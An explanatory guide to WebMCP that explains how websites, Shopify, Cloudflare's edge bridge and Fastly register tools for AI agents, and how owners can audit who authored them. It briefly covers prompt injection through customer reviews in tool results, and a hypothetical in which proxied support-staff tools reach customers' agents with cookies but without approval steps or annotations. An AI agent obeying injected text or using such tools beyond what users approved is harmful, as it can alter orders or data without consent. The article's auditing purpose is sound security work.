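# Who Writes the Tools an AI Agent Sees on a Website, and How to Audit Them

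## What is a tool on a website, and how does an agent come to see it?

WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) is a proposed browser interface through which a web page offers functions, called tools, to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as finding a flight or filling in a form. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language, an input schema (a formal statement of the values it accepts) and code that runs when an agent calls it. Walderman, Nolan and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft and Google, set out the interface in *WebMCP API Proposal*, and by December 2026 both companies' browsers had public trials of it. The tool author, the party that wrote the tool, is sometimes the site's own developer and sometimes a shop platform or delivery network that the site pays. Site owners therefore need to know which tools their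 pages offer and where those tools came from.

Without tools, an agent operates a page much as a person does, by simulating mouse clicks and typing. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP*, a page of Google's documentation, calls this actuation. The agent reads screenshots or the page's underlying structure to infer what each button is for and where to click. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration page, compares actuation with a tool call on the same booking widget, using the request "Book me Tuesday at 2pm". With actuation, the agent has to sort through about forty page elements and guess what they mean from labels and class names. When the page offers three tools instead, the agent calls the one named `bookSlot` with a date, a time, a name and an email address, and the page's code makes the booking. The proposal's backers built this demonstration, which illustrates the idea but doesn't measure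 how much faster or more reliable tool calls are.

WebMCP tools give an agent another way to use a site, but Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) points out that WebMCP does not stop the agent from using the site's other controls. If an owner removes a "place order" tool, an agent can still press the site's order button.

### One definition, field by field

A shop's page might register a search tool like this, in the form that Chrome supported in late November 2026:

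```js
const controller = new AbortController();

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'search_catalogue',
  title: 'Search the catalogue',
  description: 'Find products by keyword. Returns names, prices and reviews.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: { query: { type: 'string' } },
    required: ['query']
  },
  annotations: {
    readOnlyHint: true,
    consequentialHint: false,
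    untrustedContentHint: true
  },
  execute: async ({ query }) => searchProducts(query)
}, { signal: controller.signal });
```

The agent uses the `name` to refer to the tool. *WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, limits names to 128 characters in its April 2026 version and raises an error if a page tries to register the same name twice. The `title` is an optional label for people. The agent's language model reads the `description` to decide whether the tool fits the task. Registration fails if the description is empty, but no step in the draft compares the description with what the code does.

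`inputSchema` uses JSON Schema, a common notation for describing structured data, and here it requires one piece of text called `query`. From Chrome 159, a tool author can add an `outputSchema` that describes the result in the same way. The last part, `execute`, is the tool's code. Here it passes the query to `searchProducts`, which stands for a function that the shop's search box already uses.

Annotations are labels that help an agent decide how carefully to treat a tool. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), the main Chrome reference for the interface, defines four. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true means that the tool reads information and changes nothing, which helps an agent judge whether it can call the tool safely. Setting `consequentialHint` to true marks an action with significant or irreversible effects, such as booking a flight, transferring money or deleting data, so that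 a browser or agent can require the user's confirmation first. Setting `untrustedContentHint` to true warns the agent that it should clean or isolate the text the tool returns. For example, the search above returns customer reviews, and a stranger can write a review containing text that a language model takes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The fourth label, `debugging`, was introduced in Chrome 156 and marks tools meant for developers' own testing.

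All four default to false, which is safer for some than for others. An agent that relies on the defaults will cautiously assume that an unlabelled tool may change something, but it will also assume that the tool does nothing drastic and returns nothing suspect. Google's `bookSlot` example sets only `readOnlyHint`, to false, so its `consequentialHint` also defaults to false even though the tool makes a reservation. Any tool written to the April 2026 draft has the same gap until someone updates it, because that draft defined only `readOnlyHint`.

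Agents are not required to follow the labels. Google's example browser extension always trusts them, to show developers what difference they make (Chrome for Developers, 2026). ChatGPT asks for confirmation based on the kind of action. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists purchases, deletions, messages and changes to account permissions as actions that require confirmation, and does not make the prompt depend on any label from the site.

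### From registration to removal

A developer can put a tool on a page's tool list by calling `registerTool()` or, without JavaScript, by adding two attributes, `toolname` and `tooldescription`, to an HTML form (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Declarative API*). For a form, the browser builds the input schema from the fields, taking each field's description from its visible label unless a `toolparamdescription` attribute supplies another. When an agent calls the tool, the browser brings the form into focus and fills it in. The visitor then presses Submit, unless the developer has added the `toolautosubmit` attribute, which removes that step.

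The browser keeps the list of tools and makes it available to agents, which may be part of the browser, an extension, or a chat widget inside the page. A script in the page reads the list with `document.modelContext.getTools()`, which returns the tools in alphabetical order. Each entry gives the tool's name, title, description, schemas, annotations, window and web origin. It doesn't include the `execute` code, so a reader of the list can see what a tool is supposed to do but has to look elsewhere to find out what it actually does.

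A web origin is the scheme, host and port of a page's address (`https`, `shop.example` and 443, for instance), and browsers treat it as the boundary between sites. By default, `getTools()` returns only tools from the caller's origin. Sharing a tool with another origin requires both sides to opt in.

An agent has to open a page to learn what tools it offers, because the interface has no public directory of them. Walderman and colleagues considered a manifest, a static file that would list a site's tools in advance. They objected that a fixed list could not change with the state of the page, but left open the possibility of adding one later. A script can also register tools some seconds after the rest of the page has loaded, so an agent or a person who inspects the page too early can miss them. According to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates*, from Chrome 160 a page can call `waitForToolsUntil()`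 to signal that it is still registering tools. Agents then wait to read the list until the page is ready or ten seconds have passed.

The call itself is short. The agent's model typically picks the tool, and the software around the model sends the request with arguments that fit the schema. A script can do the same by hand:

```js
const [tool] = await document.modelContext.getTools();
await document.modelContext.executeTool(tool, { query: 'rain boots' });
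```

The browser runs the tool's code and returns its result, or `null` if the call takes the page to a new address. The agent or the user can cancel a call that takes too long.

The shop's script removes the search tool by running `controller.abort()`. An `AbortController` is a standard browser object that sends a signal, and the browser then takes every tool registered with that signal off the list. Since Chrome 153, calls already in progress can still finish. A script must hold the controller to remove such a tool, so in practice only the code that added the tool can remove it. The 2025 proposal instead had an `unregisterTool()` method that needed only the tool's name, so one script could have removed another's tool. Form tools are easier to remove, because any script can do it by deleting either of the two attributes.

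Each change to the list triggers a `toolchange` event, and a script that listens for it can read the list again. The list can change often. Tools belong to the document that registered them, so every new page starts with none, and many modern sites also swap their content without loading a new page. For those sites, Chrome's documentation gives sample code that removes all the tools of one view and registers those of the next when the visitor switches views. A product page and a checkout at the same shop may have no tools in common, and inspecting only the home page would miss both sets.

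### Inside the page, with the visitor's login

A tool's code runs in the open page, alongside the page's other JavaScript, and uses whatever session the visitor has there. If a customer has signed in to the shop, an order-status tool can fetch their orders without asking for a password. The customer has to be signed in through the browser the agent uses. ChatGPT's built-in browser, for example, keeps its own state, so a user signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again.

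This lets a tool do what the page's other scripts can do and no more. Microsoft notes that tools do not bypass a site's authentication or authorization checks, and the site's server still decides what an account may do. But the page's scripts can often do more than its visible buttons suggest. For example, Google suggests a `run_diagnostics` tool that triggers fixes otherwise buried in nested menus. OpenAI warns that site tools "may expose functionality not otherwise present on the webpage", and it lists data theft and prompt injection among the risks. A site owner who looks only at the page will therefore underestimate what some tools can do.

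### WebMCP and server-side MCP

The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools that live on a server. WebMCP borrows the shape of MCP's tools and leaves out much of the rest. Klepper and Kulikowski (2026), in *When to use WebMCP and MCP*, call it "MCP-inspired" and compare the two point by point:

| | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On a server | In the page's JavaScript |
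| When it is available | As long as the server is up | While the page is open |
| Whose login it uses | Its own credentials | The visitor's current session |
| What it offers | Tools, resources and prompts | Tools only |
| How the agent gets the tools | The user or the application adds the server | The page registers them during the visit |

The last row matters most for working out who wrote a tool. Somebody decides to connect an MCP server, usually once and from a named provider, whereas WebMCP tools come with the page. ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a website, but it discovers the site's tools automatically and the user installs nothing. The user's consent therefore covers the site and whatever tools it has that day.

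Walderman and colleagues put the browser in the middle so that pages would keep working as MCP changes from version to version, and so that browsers could apply the web's existing security rules to tool calls. A company can run both an MCP server for background work and WebMCP tools on its pages, in which case a review of one will miss the other.

### Status in December 2026

WebMCP is a draft specification from a Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body behind many web standards. According to its own status note, the draft has not become an official standard and is not yet on the formal path towards becoming one. The group's minutes of 25 June 2026 (W3C, 2026) record that it was ready to request reviews of the architecture, privacy and security. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser support, noted a negative position from at least one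 vendor and described the feature in its current form as very unlikely ever to count as supported across the major browsers.

Chrome opened an origin trial of WebMCP with version 149 in June 2026, and Edge offers one from version 159, according to Microsoft's documentation of 2 December. An origin trial lets live sites use an experimental feature for a limited time if they register and add a token to their pages. Developers can also turn on WebMCP on their own machines with a browser setting.

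ChatGPT is the best documented of the agents. OpenAI added "site tools" to the browser in its desktop app in August 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser* reported that two of its agents, ChatGPT Work and Codex, could use them. A grey arrow in the address bar shows that a page has tools, and it turns blue while ChatGPT is using them. Clicking the arrow lists the tools and shows whether each can read information or make changes. ChatGPT does not support tools that come only from embedded content, and it does not use site tools in Chrome. Browser Run, a service that hosts browsers for agents to drive, has been able to find and call WebMCP tools since April, according to Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds WebMCP support* (2026). Extensions can also find and call them. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* reported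 in June that Google had described support in its own assistant, Gemini in Chrome, as coming soon but had given no date.

The interface has changed so quickly that many code samples are out of date. The 2025 proposal placed everything under `navigator.modelContext` and included a `provideContext()` method that cleared the tool list before adding new entries. W3C TAG's *Question* (2026), an issue filed in May 2026 with the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, explained that this location was a problem because a browser can reuse the `navigator` object from one document to the next, while a set of tools belongs to a single document. The interface moved to `document.modelContext`, and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, later removed the old name, as Mozilla's *Sync PR 61186* records. A search of a site's code for tools should cover both names, since a script that still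 uses the old one may fail in a current browser without anyone noticing.

### How code reaches a page

Several companies may supply parts of the page a visitor sees at a single address. The page starts out on the origin server, which is the site's own server. ("Origin" has a different meaning in "web origin".) Many sites put an edge proxy, a service such as Cloudflare or Fastly, between the visitor and the origin server, and it can change pages in transit. The page may also load third-party scripts, which are code from other companies, such as an analytics counter, a chat window or a review widget.

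Once they are in the page, all of these scripts have the page's own powers, including the ability to call `registerTool()`. For example, a review widget's script on `https://shop.example` runs under the shop's web origin, whichever server it came from. An iframe is a separate document embedded in the page. If it comes from another web origin, it keeps that origin and cannot register tools unless the surrounding page grants permission.

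Large providers are starting to supply tools for their customers' websites. In August 2026, Shopify announced live tools across its merchants' storefronts, and a day later Cloudflare previewed a service that adds tools at the edge proxy, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*.

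## Which tools do platforms and plugins add by default?

Shopify, a company that hosts online shops, adds WebMCP tools to every shop that uses its standard kind of theme. Its developer reference page, *Web MCP tools*, listed seventeen of them in late November 2026. An agent can use these tools to search a shop's products, fill the cart and place an order once the buyer has confirmed it. Shopify wrote the tools' descriptions and code, and a merchant can have these tools without knowing it.

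Most Shopify merchants use the standard themes written in Liquid, Shopify's template language, and Shopify hosts and renders their pages. Others build and run a separate storefront, for example with Hydrogen, Shopify's JavaScript library for custom shops. The tools appear in both kinds of shop, but Shopify documents a way to turn them off only for Hydrogen.

### What Shopify's tools can do

This table sorts the tools by the effects that Shopify describes:

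| Group | Return information | Move the shopper to another page | Change the cart or checkout | Place an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | `search_catalog`, `browse_store`, `get_product` | `show_variant` | | |
| Cart | `get_cart` | | `create_cart`, `update_cart`, `cancel_cart` | |
| Checkout and orders | `get_checkout` | `proceed_to_checkout`, `navigate_checkout`, `navigate_to_storefront`, `manage_orders` | `update_checkout` | `complete_checkout` |
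| Store information | `ask_business`, `get_ucp_profile` | | | |

`browse_store` and `get_product` mainly return information, but an agent can also use them to take the shopper to the relevant page. Shopify's reference doesn't give the tools' annotations, so an owner has to call `getTools()` on a live page to see which tools carry `readOnlyHint` or `consequentialHint`.

`update_cart` is the easiest to misuse because it sets the cart to exactly the items the agent sends and removes anything else. If a shopper has boots and socks in the cart and asks for a hat, the agent must send all three items. If it sends only the hat, the tool removes the boots and socks. Shopify built in one safeguard against an agent working from an old copy of the cart. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool changes nothing and returns the current cart. The safeguard doesn't help when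 the agent has read the current cart but leaves out an item by mistake.

`ask_business` answers questions about topics such as returns, shipping and opening hours. If the shop offers agents its own question-answering service, the tool forwards the question to it. Otherwise, the tool answers from the shop's published policies and FAQ pages, so an agent may repeat an outdated returns policy to customers if the merchant has left it online. The other information tool, `get_ucp_profile`, returns the shop's profile under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases by agents. An agent can use the profile to check which platform runs the shop.

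The tool list changes when the buyer reaches checkout. There, `update_checkout` can replace the buyer's contact details, delivery choice, discount codes and payment, and `complete_checkout` places the order after the buyer confirms it. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* explains that these tools act on the checkout open in the tab and use its normal validation. If a payment needs an extra security check, the buyer completes it on the page.

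Some checkouts get no tools, including those embedded in another site or app and those for business-to-business sales, draft orders, or carts with goods from another shop. Testing an ordinary purchase will not show an owner how the shop's business-to-business checkout behaves.

### How a tool call changes the cart

Shopify's tools work on the shopper's live session. If an agent adds boots, they appear in the cart the shopper is looking at, and if the agent opens a product page, the shopper's tab goes to that page. `manage_orders` takes the shopper to their order history, and prompts them to log in first if they aren't logged in.

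The cart tools change the cart indirectly, by calling `updateCart`, one of a small set of functions that Shopify puts on every Liquid storefront so that apps can work with any theme. Shopify introduced these functions in a June changelog entry, *Standard storefront events and actions* (2026), a few weeks before the tools appeared. What happens after the call depends on the theme, according to Shopify's *Standard storefront actions*.

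If the theme's developer has done nothing, Shopify's default code saves the change and then tries to refresh the cart on the screen. It checks for two common theme designs and, if it finds neither, reloads the whole page. Shopify's *Standard storefront events and actions* warns that a reload loses the shopper's scroll position and anything they had typed. A customer could therefore lose a half-written gift message when an agent adds an item to the cart.

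The developer can avoid this by supplying a function that runs in place of the default. It might open a cart drawer (a panel that slides in from the side) or update the item counter. When the change succeeds, the page also sends out an event, and any app that listens for it can run its own code. So one call to `update_cart` may run code from Shopify, the theme's developer and several app makers.

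Two shops can therefore have identical tool definitions and still behave differently. If an agent's cart change goes wrong, the cause may be the theme or an app, even though Shopify wrote the tool.

### When the tools arrived

Shopify first documented the tools for Hydrogen. In its *Developer preview release notes* (2026), dated 9 July, Shopify told developers that the tools would load by default and explained how to opt out. It gave Liquid merchants no such notice at that point.

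The tools reached Liquid shops in July anyway. nekuda, a company that makes a shopping-agent extension for Chrome, noticed a new script on shops that Shopify hosts and wrote about it in *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*. The company checked at least eleven shops by hand, including Reebok, Steve Madden and Fenty Beauty, and found the same ten tools on every page. None of the ten could place an order. This check of well-known brands shows that some shops had the tools before any public announcement, but not that every shop had them.

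In *Injected WebMCP loader leaks globals*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the developer opal reported that Shopify's script had claimed the names `d`, `n` and `s` across the whole page. Any other script that declared one of those names in the usual modern way then failed to run, and tools that compress code often produce such names. On opal's shop, a script that loads links in advance to speed up browsing stopped working, with "no changelog notice and no opt-out". The bug occurred even without an agent. A reply promised a fix very shortly.

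Shopify announced the tools to Liquid merchants on 5 August. Its *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) described them as live that day on every Liquid storefront, with nothing to install or configure. The entry's metadata also gives an effective date of 21 August, which the text doesn't explain.

The tools were live before the later date, 21 August, though some readers have taken it as the launch, including Aggarwal (2026) in *Shopify just gave every store a free agent API*. Shopify called them live on 5 August, and nekuda was already using them in July. The same field in Shopify's June entry about the cart functions holds a date more than two weeks before the entry went up, so the field doesn't follow the announcement date either. A merchant who wants to trace an odd change to a customer's cart should search the records from early July.

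Shopify has since added to the set. Its *Changelog* lists WebMCP support for checkout under September and the general release of the new Hydrogen, version 2026-10, under October.

### Who can turn the tools off

Shopify's developer documentation describes a setting that Hydrogen developers can change to turn the tools off, but no equivalent for Liquid shops. The forum reply to opal included a promise to fix the bug but did not address the complaint about opting out. Shopify's support staff may know of an undocumented setting, so a merchant who wants one should ask them.

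A developer could give the theme a cart function that refuses every change, but the shop's apps call the same function, so they would break along with the agent's cart tools. The catalogue tools would remain.

Developers of custom shops have more choice:

| Storefront | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify Liquid theme | On | Nobody at the shop, as far as Shopify documents |
| Hydrogen 2026-10 | On, if the shop loads Shopify's standard scripts | The shop's developer, by setting `webMcp` to `false` |
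| Vercel's Shopify template | Off | The shop's developer, by setting `shopify.webmcp.isEnabled` to `true` |

A developer can add Hydrogen's default tools without meaning to, because they come with `ShopifyScripts`, a component the developer may want only for setting up the shop's country, language and cart functions. The tools' code comes from Shopify's servers when the page loads, so a search of the shop's own code for `update_cart` may find nothing.

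Vercel, a company that hosts websites, takes the opposite approach in its ready-made shop template, which connects to Shopify. Vercel's *WebMCP* (2026), the guide to this part of the template, advises developers to turn the tools on only for active testing, because the browser interface may change or disappear. According to the guide, Shopify defines and hosts the tools and may update them at any time. The template can't select or change individual tools, so developers can only turn the whole set on or off.

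A site's records should therefore list who wrote each tool separately from who enabled it. On a Liquid shop, Shopify wrote and enabled the tools. On a shop built with Vercel's template, Shopify wrote the tools, but the shop's own developer enabled them.

### Other platforms and plugins

storekit, an online ordering platform for restaurants, keeps its tools off until its staff enable them for an account. storekit's *WebMCP Tools* gives the reason: the company can switch the tools off again without releasing new code. They work only on storekit's own ordering address, because the Chrome trial token covers that one web origin. A restaurant that uses its own domain has no tools, even if it wants them.

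The platform also lets agents do less than Shopify does. An agent can search the menu, fill the basket and choose delivery or pickup, but it can't enter a discount code, open the checkout or pay. storekit has since added tools for menu filters. An agent can set an allergen or diet filter only where the page has filter controls, so the customer can always bring back any dishes it hides. storekit marks every tool that changes something as a write, and an agent that respects the label will ask the customer before using such a tool.

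TYPO3, a content management system, has an experimental extension that adds no ready-made tools. According to TYPO3's *Troubleshooting*, nothing registers until a developer adds a snippet to the page template and writes a "provider", the code that defines a tool. The site's developer therefore writes the tool, and the extension only puts it on the page. But a definition can include text that the site's editors control, so the developer may not have written every word an agent reads.

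Other WordPress plugins can add scripts to a page, and so can tag managers, which let marketing staff add third-party scripts without changing the site's code. An audit should cover both, whether or not their documentation mentions WebMCP. It should also cover services outside the site's software, such as Cloudflare, which supplies ready-made tool packs at the edge proxy.

### Should the tools be on by default?

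Shopify turned the tools on for every shop, so someone selling candles from home has the same tools as Reebok. The best argument for this approach is that many small shops have no developer to write an input schema. If tools required setup, large brands would have them but most small shops would not, and agents would have to guess which buttons to use on the small shops' sites.

Central maintenance also helps because browser makers keep changing WebMCP. According to Shopify's reference, Chrome 153 accepts a tool's arguments only as text, but Chrome planned to accept objects and phase out text two versions later. Shopify can adjust one script for all its Liquid shops, whereas a merchant with hand-written tools has to notice the change and fix them. But a fault in that script can affect many shops at once. For example, opal's bug affected any shop with a clashing name in its code, and only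 Shopify could fix it.

The main objection is that merchants never decided to add these tools. As Aggarwal put it, "Nobody was asked." A defender of Shopify could reply that hosted platforms change their customers' pages all the time, that merchants pay Shopify partly so they don't have to approve each change, and that the tools mostly do what a shopper can already do by hand. This is a fair defence of a new button style, but it is weaker for a feature that lets software change a customer's cart. It is weaker still for the order-placing tool added later, because merchants who had looked at the original ten tools and were happy with them had not agreed to that one.

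Critics also point out that one set of tools can't suit every shop. Blend Commerce, an agency that helps Shopify merchants increase sales, tried the standard tools on a draft of its own site. The agency sells services, and its co-founder Peter Gardner wrote in a newsletter that nobody needs help adding a service to a basket. His larger complaint was that the standard tools can be used to complete an order but not to check which size will fit a customer or whether two parts work together.

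Blend Commerce wrote twelve tools of its own. Google's inspector found all twelve and ran one, and OpenAI's Codex ran another, but in one test ChatGPT found the tools and did its own research instead of using them. The agency sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to find the standard set lacking. Still, the standard set does leave some tools out, and merchants can add them without giving up the defaults.

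There is some evidence, though not much, that Shopify caused faults by putting the same tools on every page. nekuda reported that some tools broke on some pages for this reason, but didn't specify which tools or how often. It still thought a single set was probably the right choice at launch, because one set is much easier to manage across so many shops. Shopify has since given checkout its own tools, which addresses part of the criticism.

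Most of the arguments for turning the tools on by default are sound, but they don't justify leaving out an off switch. If Shopify added one, few merchants would use it, so small shops would keep nearly all the benefit. Hydrogen already has such a setting, and storekit's arrangement shows that a platform can manage one for customers who have no developer. If opal had been able to disable the script, the shop could have restored its broken feature immediately instead of waiting for Shopify.

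A switch could make merchants feel safer than they are, so Shopify would need to remind them that agents can still click. Merchants also seem to lose little by turning the tools off for now. Gardner, whose agency sells custom tools and so has little reason to understate demand, described current use as "low… very low".

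## How does an edge proxy add tools that the site's server never sent?

An edge proxy can add tools to a page as the page travels from the site's server to the visitor. On 6 August 2026, Cloudflare released a preview of a service that does this, according to Jones, Samborski and Liao's *Everything we launched during Agents Week*. Customers turn the service on in a dashboard and change nothing on the origin server. A developer therefore won't find the tools by searching the site's code. Running a copy of the site on a laptop won't reveal them either, because those pages never pass through Cloudflare.

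### From a dashboard switch to a list of tools

Rowe, in *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, describes how the preview works. An administrator turns on WebMCP for a domain and chooses from a list of tool packs, which are groups of ready-made tools that a customer turns on or off together. From then on, Cloudflare adds one line to each HTML page it delivers, much like this:

```html
<script type="module" data-packs="c2pa,mcp-server-client"
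        data-mcp-url="/mcp" src="/.webmcp/bridge.js"></script>
```

The line loads a bridge script, which registers the tools once the page has loaded. `data-packs` lists the chosen packs, and `data-mcp-url` gives the address of the site's MCP server, if the site has one. The browser requests the script from the site's own address, such as `https://shop.example/.webmcp/bridge.js`, but Cloudflare intercepts the request and supplies the file. The script's address therefore gives an owner no clue about where it came from, unlike the address of a review widget, which often loads from its maker's domain.

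When the script runs, it looks for the browser's WebMCP interface. If the browser has none, the script stops and the page behaves as it did before. Otherwise, the script combines the chosen packs into one list and calls `registerTool()` for each tool.

The script may find no interface even in Chrome. A live site needs an origin trial token, which Rowe doesn't mention, so the owner may have to add it separately. Rowe suggests testing the site with Browser Run, Cloudflare's remote browser, but that might not reveal a missing token. The Browser Run changelog describes sessions that run a test version of Chrome with WebMCP available, so a site's tools could appear there and still be missing for ordinary visitors.

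Unlike Shopify's tools, the service is off until a site administrator enables it. Both packs in the preview are then active unless the administrator turns one off. Cloudflare does not appear to have changed the packs or their defaults since August. The later WebMCP changes in its Browser Run changelog affect the agent's side, where Cloudflare's remote browsers moved to `document.modelContext`.

Rowe wrote that more packs would appear in the dashboard as Cloudflare released them, so the dashboard is a better guide to the available packs than the August announcement. The setting may be hard to find, because Rowe places it under Agent Readiness > WebMCP, while InfoQ's *CloudFlare Previews Automatic WebMCP Support for Web Pages* places it under Agent Readiness > Labs.

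### Content Credentials: two fixed tools

The Content Credentials pack lets an agent read the signed records that some cameras and editing programs attach to images. These records use a format called C2PA and can list an image's creator, the software used and the edits made. The tool `scan_images_c2pa` checks every image on the page for these records and returns a short summary of each. `inspect_image_c2pa` returns the full record for one image, including its edit history, stated author and signing certificate. Cloudflare wrote both tools, and they are the same on every site.

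The tools read the records but don't check the signatures, so they wouldn't detect that a forger had written Adobe's name into a file. According to Rowe, every result includes `signatureVerified: false` so that an agent won't mistake a claim for a verified fact. But Rowe's sample output from the scan includes `signedBy: "Adobe Inc."` and doesn't show that field. Rowe may have shortened the sample. If not, an agent that runs only the scan could tell a reader that Adobe signed a picture when nobody has checked the signature.

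### Site MCP Server: whatever the server lists

The Site MCP Server pack is for sites that already run an MCP server, and it has no tools of its own. When a page loads, the bridge script sends a `tools/list` request to the site's `/mcp` address, or to another address the site has set. The server replies with each tool's name, description and input schema. The bridge then registers a stand-in, called a proxy, for each tool.

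For example, if a shop's MCP server has an `order_status` tool, the shop's pages will have one too. When an agent calls it, the proxy sends the server a request like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "order_status", "arguments": { "order": "1042" } }
}
```

The proxy's request includes the visitor's cookies for the site, small pieces of data that let a server recognise a signed-in visitor. The server looks up the order, and the proxy passes the answer back to the agent unchanged.

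Both packs run in the visitor's browser and, where needed, use the site's own MCP server. Rowe expects some later packs to use Cloudflare's servers as well, for example to summarise a site map with a language model. An owner who approved the service because its tools ran in the browser would need to reassess it before turning on one of those packs.

Developers had argued about this kind of forwarding months earlier in *WebMCP proxy to MCP Server?*, a discussion started by Enrico T (2026), who was working on a similar bridge. Idan Levin replied that forwarding made sense for tools that only fetch data, such as product search, stock checks and order status. Levin argued that tools that depend on the open page, such as one that adds an item to the cart, should be written in the page itself because they need the visitor's session and the live display.

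Cloudflare's pack doesn't make Levin's distinction and, in Rowe's example, registers every tool on the server's list. If one of them adds boots to the cart, the server may record the boots while the page still shows an empty cart, because the proxy returns the answer without updating the display. Levin's distinction also has a weakness, because even a tool that only looks up an order needs the visitor's login so the server can identify whose order it is.

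François Beaufort, a co-author of Chrome's WebMCP documentation, doubted that a bridge was the right approach. For tools that only fetch data, he suggested a page could state the address of its MCP server and let agents connect directly. Those agents would normally use their own credentials, as other MCP clients do, instead of the visitor's cookies.

### Who wrote a proxied tool?

Three parties have a hand in the shop's `order_status` tool. The developer of the MCP server wrote the name, description and schema, as well as the code that looks up the order. Cloudflare wrote the code that registers the tool on the page and forwards the call. An administrator of the shop's Cloudflare account turned on the pack, perhaps without reading any of the descriptions. Each of them can change what an agent finds on the page without the web team deploying a new version of the site:

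| Party | What it contributed | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server's developer | The text an agent reads and the work done on the server | Add, remove or rewrite tools, which pages pick up the next time they load |
| Cloudflare | The bridge script | How the bridge registers tools and forwards calls |
| Cloudflare account administrator | The decision to enable the pack | Turn the service or a pack on or off |

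The MCP server's developer is the tool's main author, because that person wrote both its code and the description the model reads. But a record that named only the developer would be of limited use when something went wrong. If `order_status` returned the wrong date, the developer would probably have to fix it. If it stopped working on every site at once, the bridge would more likely be the cause. If the shop never meant to offer the tool to customers, the administrator could remove it fastest.

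The MCP server's developer may work for a supplier that runs the server for the shop. In that case, someone outside the shop could rewrite a tool description and change what customers' agents read on the shop's pages the same day.

nekuda, in *Cloudflare Agents Week Recap*, wrote that Cloudflare makes the connection easier but leaves the website's team to decide which tools to offer. That doesn't apply to Content Credentials, whose tools Cloudflare chose. It is closer to the truth for the Site MCP Server pack, but the team may have chosen those tools for a different set of users, and the pack offers them to every visitor's agent.

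An earlier Cloudflare product, an experimental function called `registerWebMcp()`, left more of the decisions to the site's developers. A developer adds it to the page's code, so it can go through the same review as any other change. The developer can supply a login token for each request and add a prefix to each tool's name, so that `search` becomes `remote.search`. Someone reading the tool list can then tell which tools came from the MCP server. Rowe's example registers each proxy under the name the server gave the tool.

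Using the original name could also cause a clash. Cloudflare's documentation for `registerWebMcp()` warned that tools with the same name could collide silently. WebMCP's April 2026 draft doesn't allow duplicate names, so the proxy can't use `order_status` if the shop's script has already registered a tool with that name. If the bridge runs first, the shop's own tool fails.

According to its documentation, the older function also has no way to leave out individual tools or rewrite a description before it reaches the browser. By default, it updates the tools on an open page whenever the server sends notice of a change, so a description can change during a visit. According to Rowe, the new bridge fetches the tool list only when the page loads.

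### When the MCP server was built for someone else

The Site MCP Server pack can give visitors' agents access to tools that a company built for other users. The following example is inferred from the published code, not taken from a reported incident.

Suppose the shop built its MCP server for its support staff, who reach it through an AI application that signs in with an access token and requires their approval for each change. The description of one tool, `change_delivery_address`, includes an instruction to use it once the customer has confirmed their identity by phone. Later, an administrator turns on WebMCP to help customers' agents and leaves both packs active. When a customer signs in and opens a product page, the page's tools will include `change_delivery_address` if the server gives the bridge its full list. Any call to that tool will include the customer's cookies.

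The result depends on how the server checks who is calling:

- If the server accepts only access tokens, it rejects the call. It may also refuse to list its tools, in which case the page gets none.
- If the server accepts the website's cookies, the tool runs as the signed-in customer. A developer could allow this by accident, for example by reusing the website's login code for the MCP server.
- If the server checks nothing, anyone who knew the address could already call the tool. The bridge makes it easier to find.

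The case with the cookies is the most worrying, although the harm is limited. The tool can do no more than the page's other scripts, and the customer could probably change the address by hand. But before the administrator turned on the pack, agents visiting the site would not have found a tool for changing addresses on their list. Because agents can act within a signed-in session, Chrome for Developers (2026) said in June that it was critical for developers to protect their agents against malicious input.

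The change also removes a safeguard, because the support staff's application asked for approval before changing anything and the customer's agent might not. In Rowe's code, the proxy copies the tool's name, description and schema but no annotations, so an agent that relies on `consequentialHint` would not treat a change of address as a significant action. The older `registerWebMcp()` function does handle `readOnlyHint`.

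Rowe's code is probably a simplified version of the script that Cloudflare runs. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* reported that the July 2026 version of MCP requires a protocol version header on every POST request, which Rowe's example omits. The real bridge may also copy annotations, and an owner can find out by looking at the tools on a live page. It is more important to check whether `/mcp` accepts the website's cookies.

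### Fastly's method: guess what each form does

Fastly, another edge provider, has built a proof of concept that turns a site's existing forms into tools, with no bridge script and no MCP server. Speek describes how it works in *Instantly AI-Agent-Ready with WebMCP on Demand*. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, dates the post to 31 August 2026.

As a page passes through Fastly's servers, a program examines each form's address, field names, field types, labels and sample text. It then uses fixed rules, not a language model, to guess what the form is for. For example, it treats a form as a flight search if two fields are named `origin` and `destination`, their sample text is `SFO` and `JFK`, and a date field sits beside them. An email field next to a password field suggests a login form.

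Once the program has classified a form, it adds the attributes that a developer would otherwise write by hand. With a shortened description, the opening tag of Speek's flight form looks roughly like this when it reaches the browser:

```html
<form method="POST" action="/search" toolname="search_flights"
      tooldescription="Find flights for a given date" toolautosubmit>
```

The program also writes a description of each field, for instance that the departure airport needs a three-letter code. This could help on many sites, because plenty of forms have no labels for Chrome to use instead. Even when there is a label, if it reads only "From", an agent can't tell whether to enter a city or an airport code.

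Speek doesn't explain how the program can classify a form by its fields before naming the tool. The program edits the page piece by piece as it streams past, and the tool's name has to go in the form's opening tag, which arrives before any of the fields. To classify the form first, the program would have to hold that tag back until the fields arrived.

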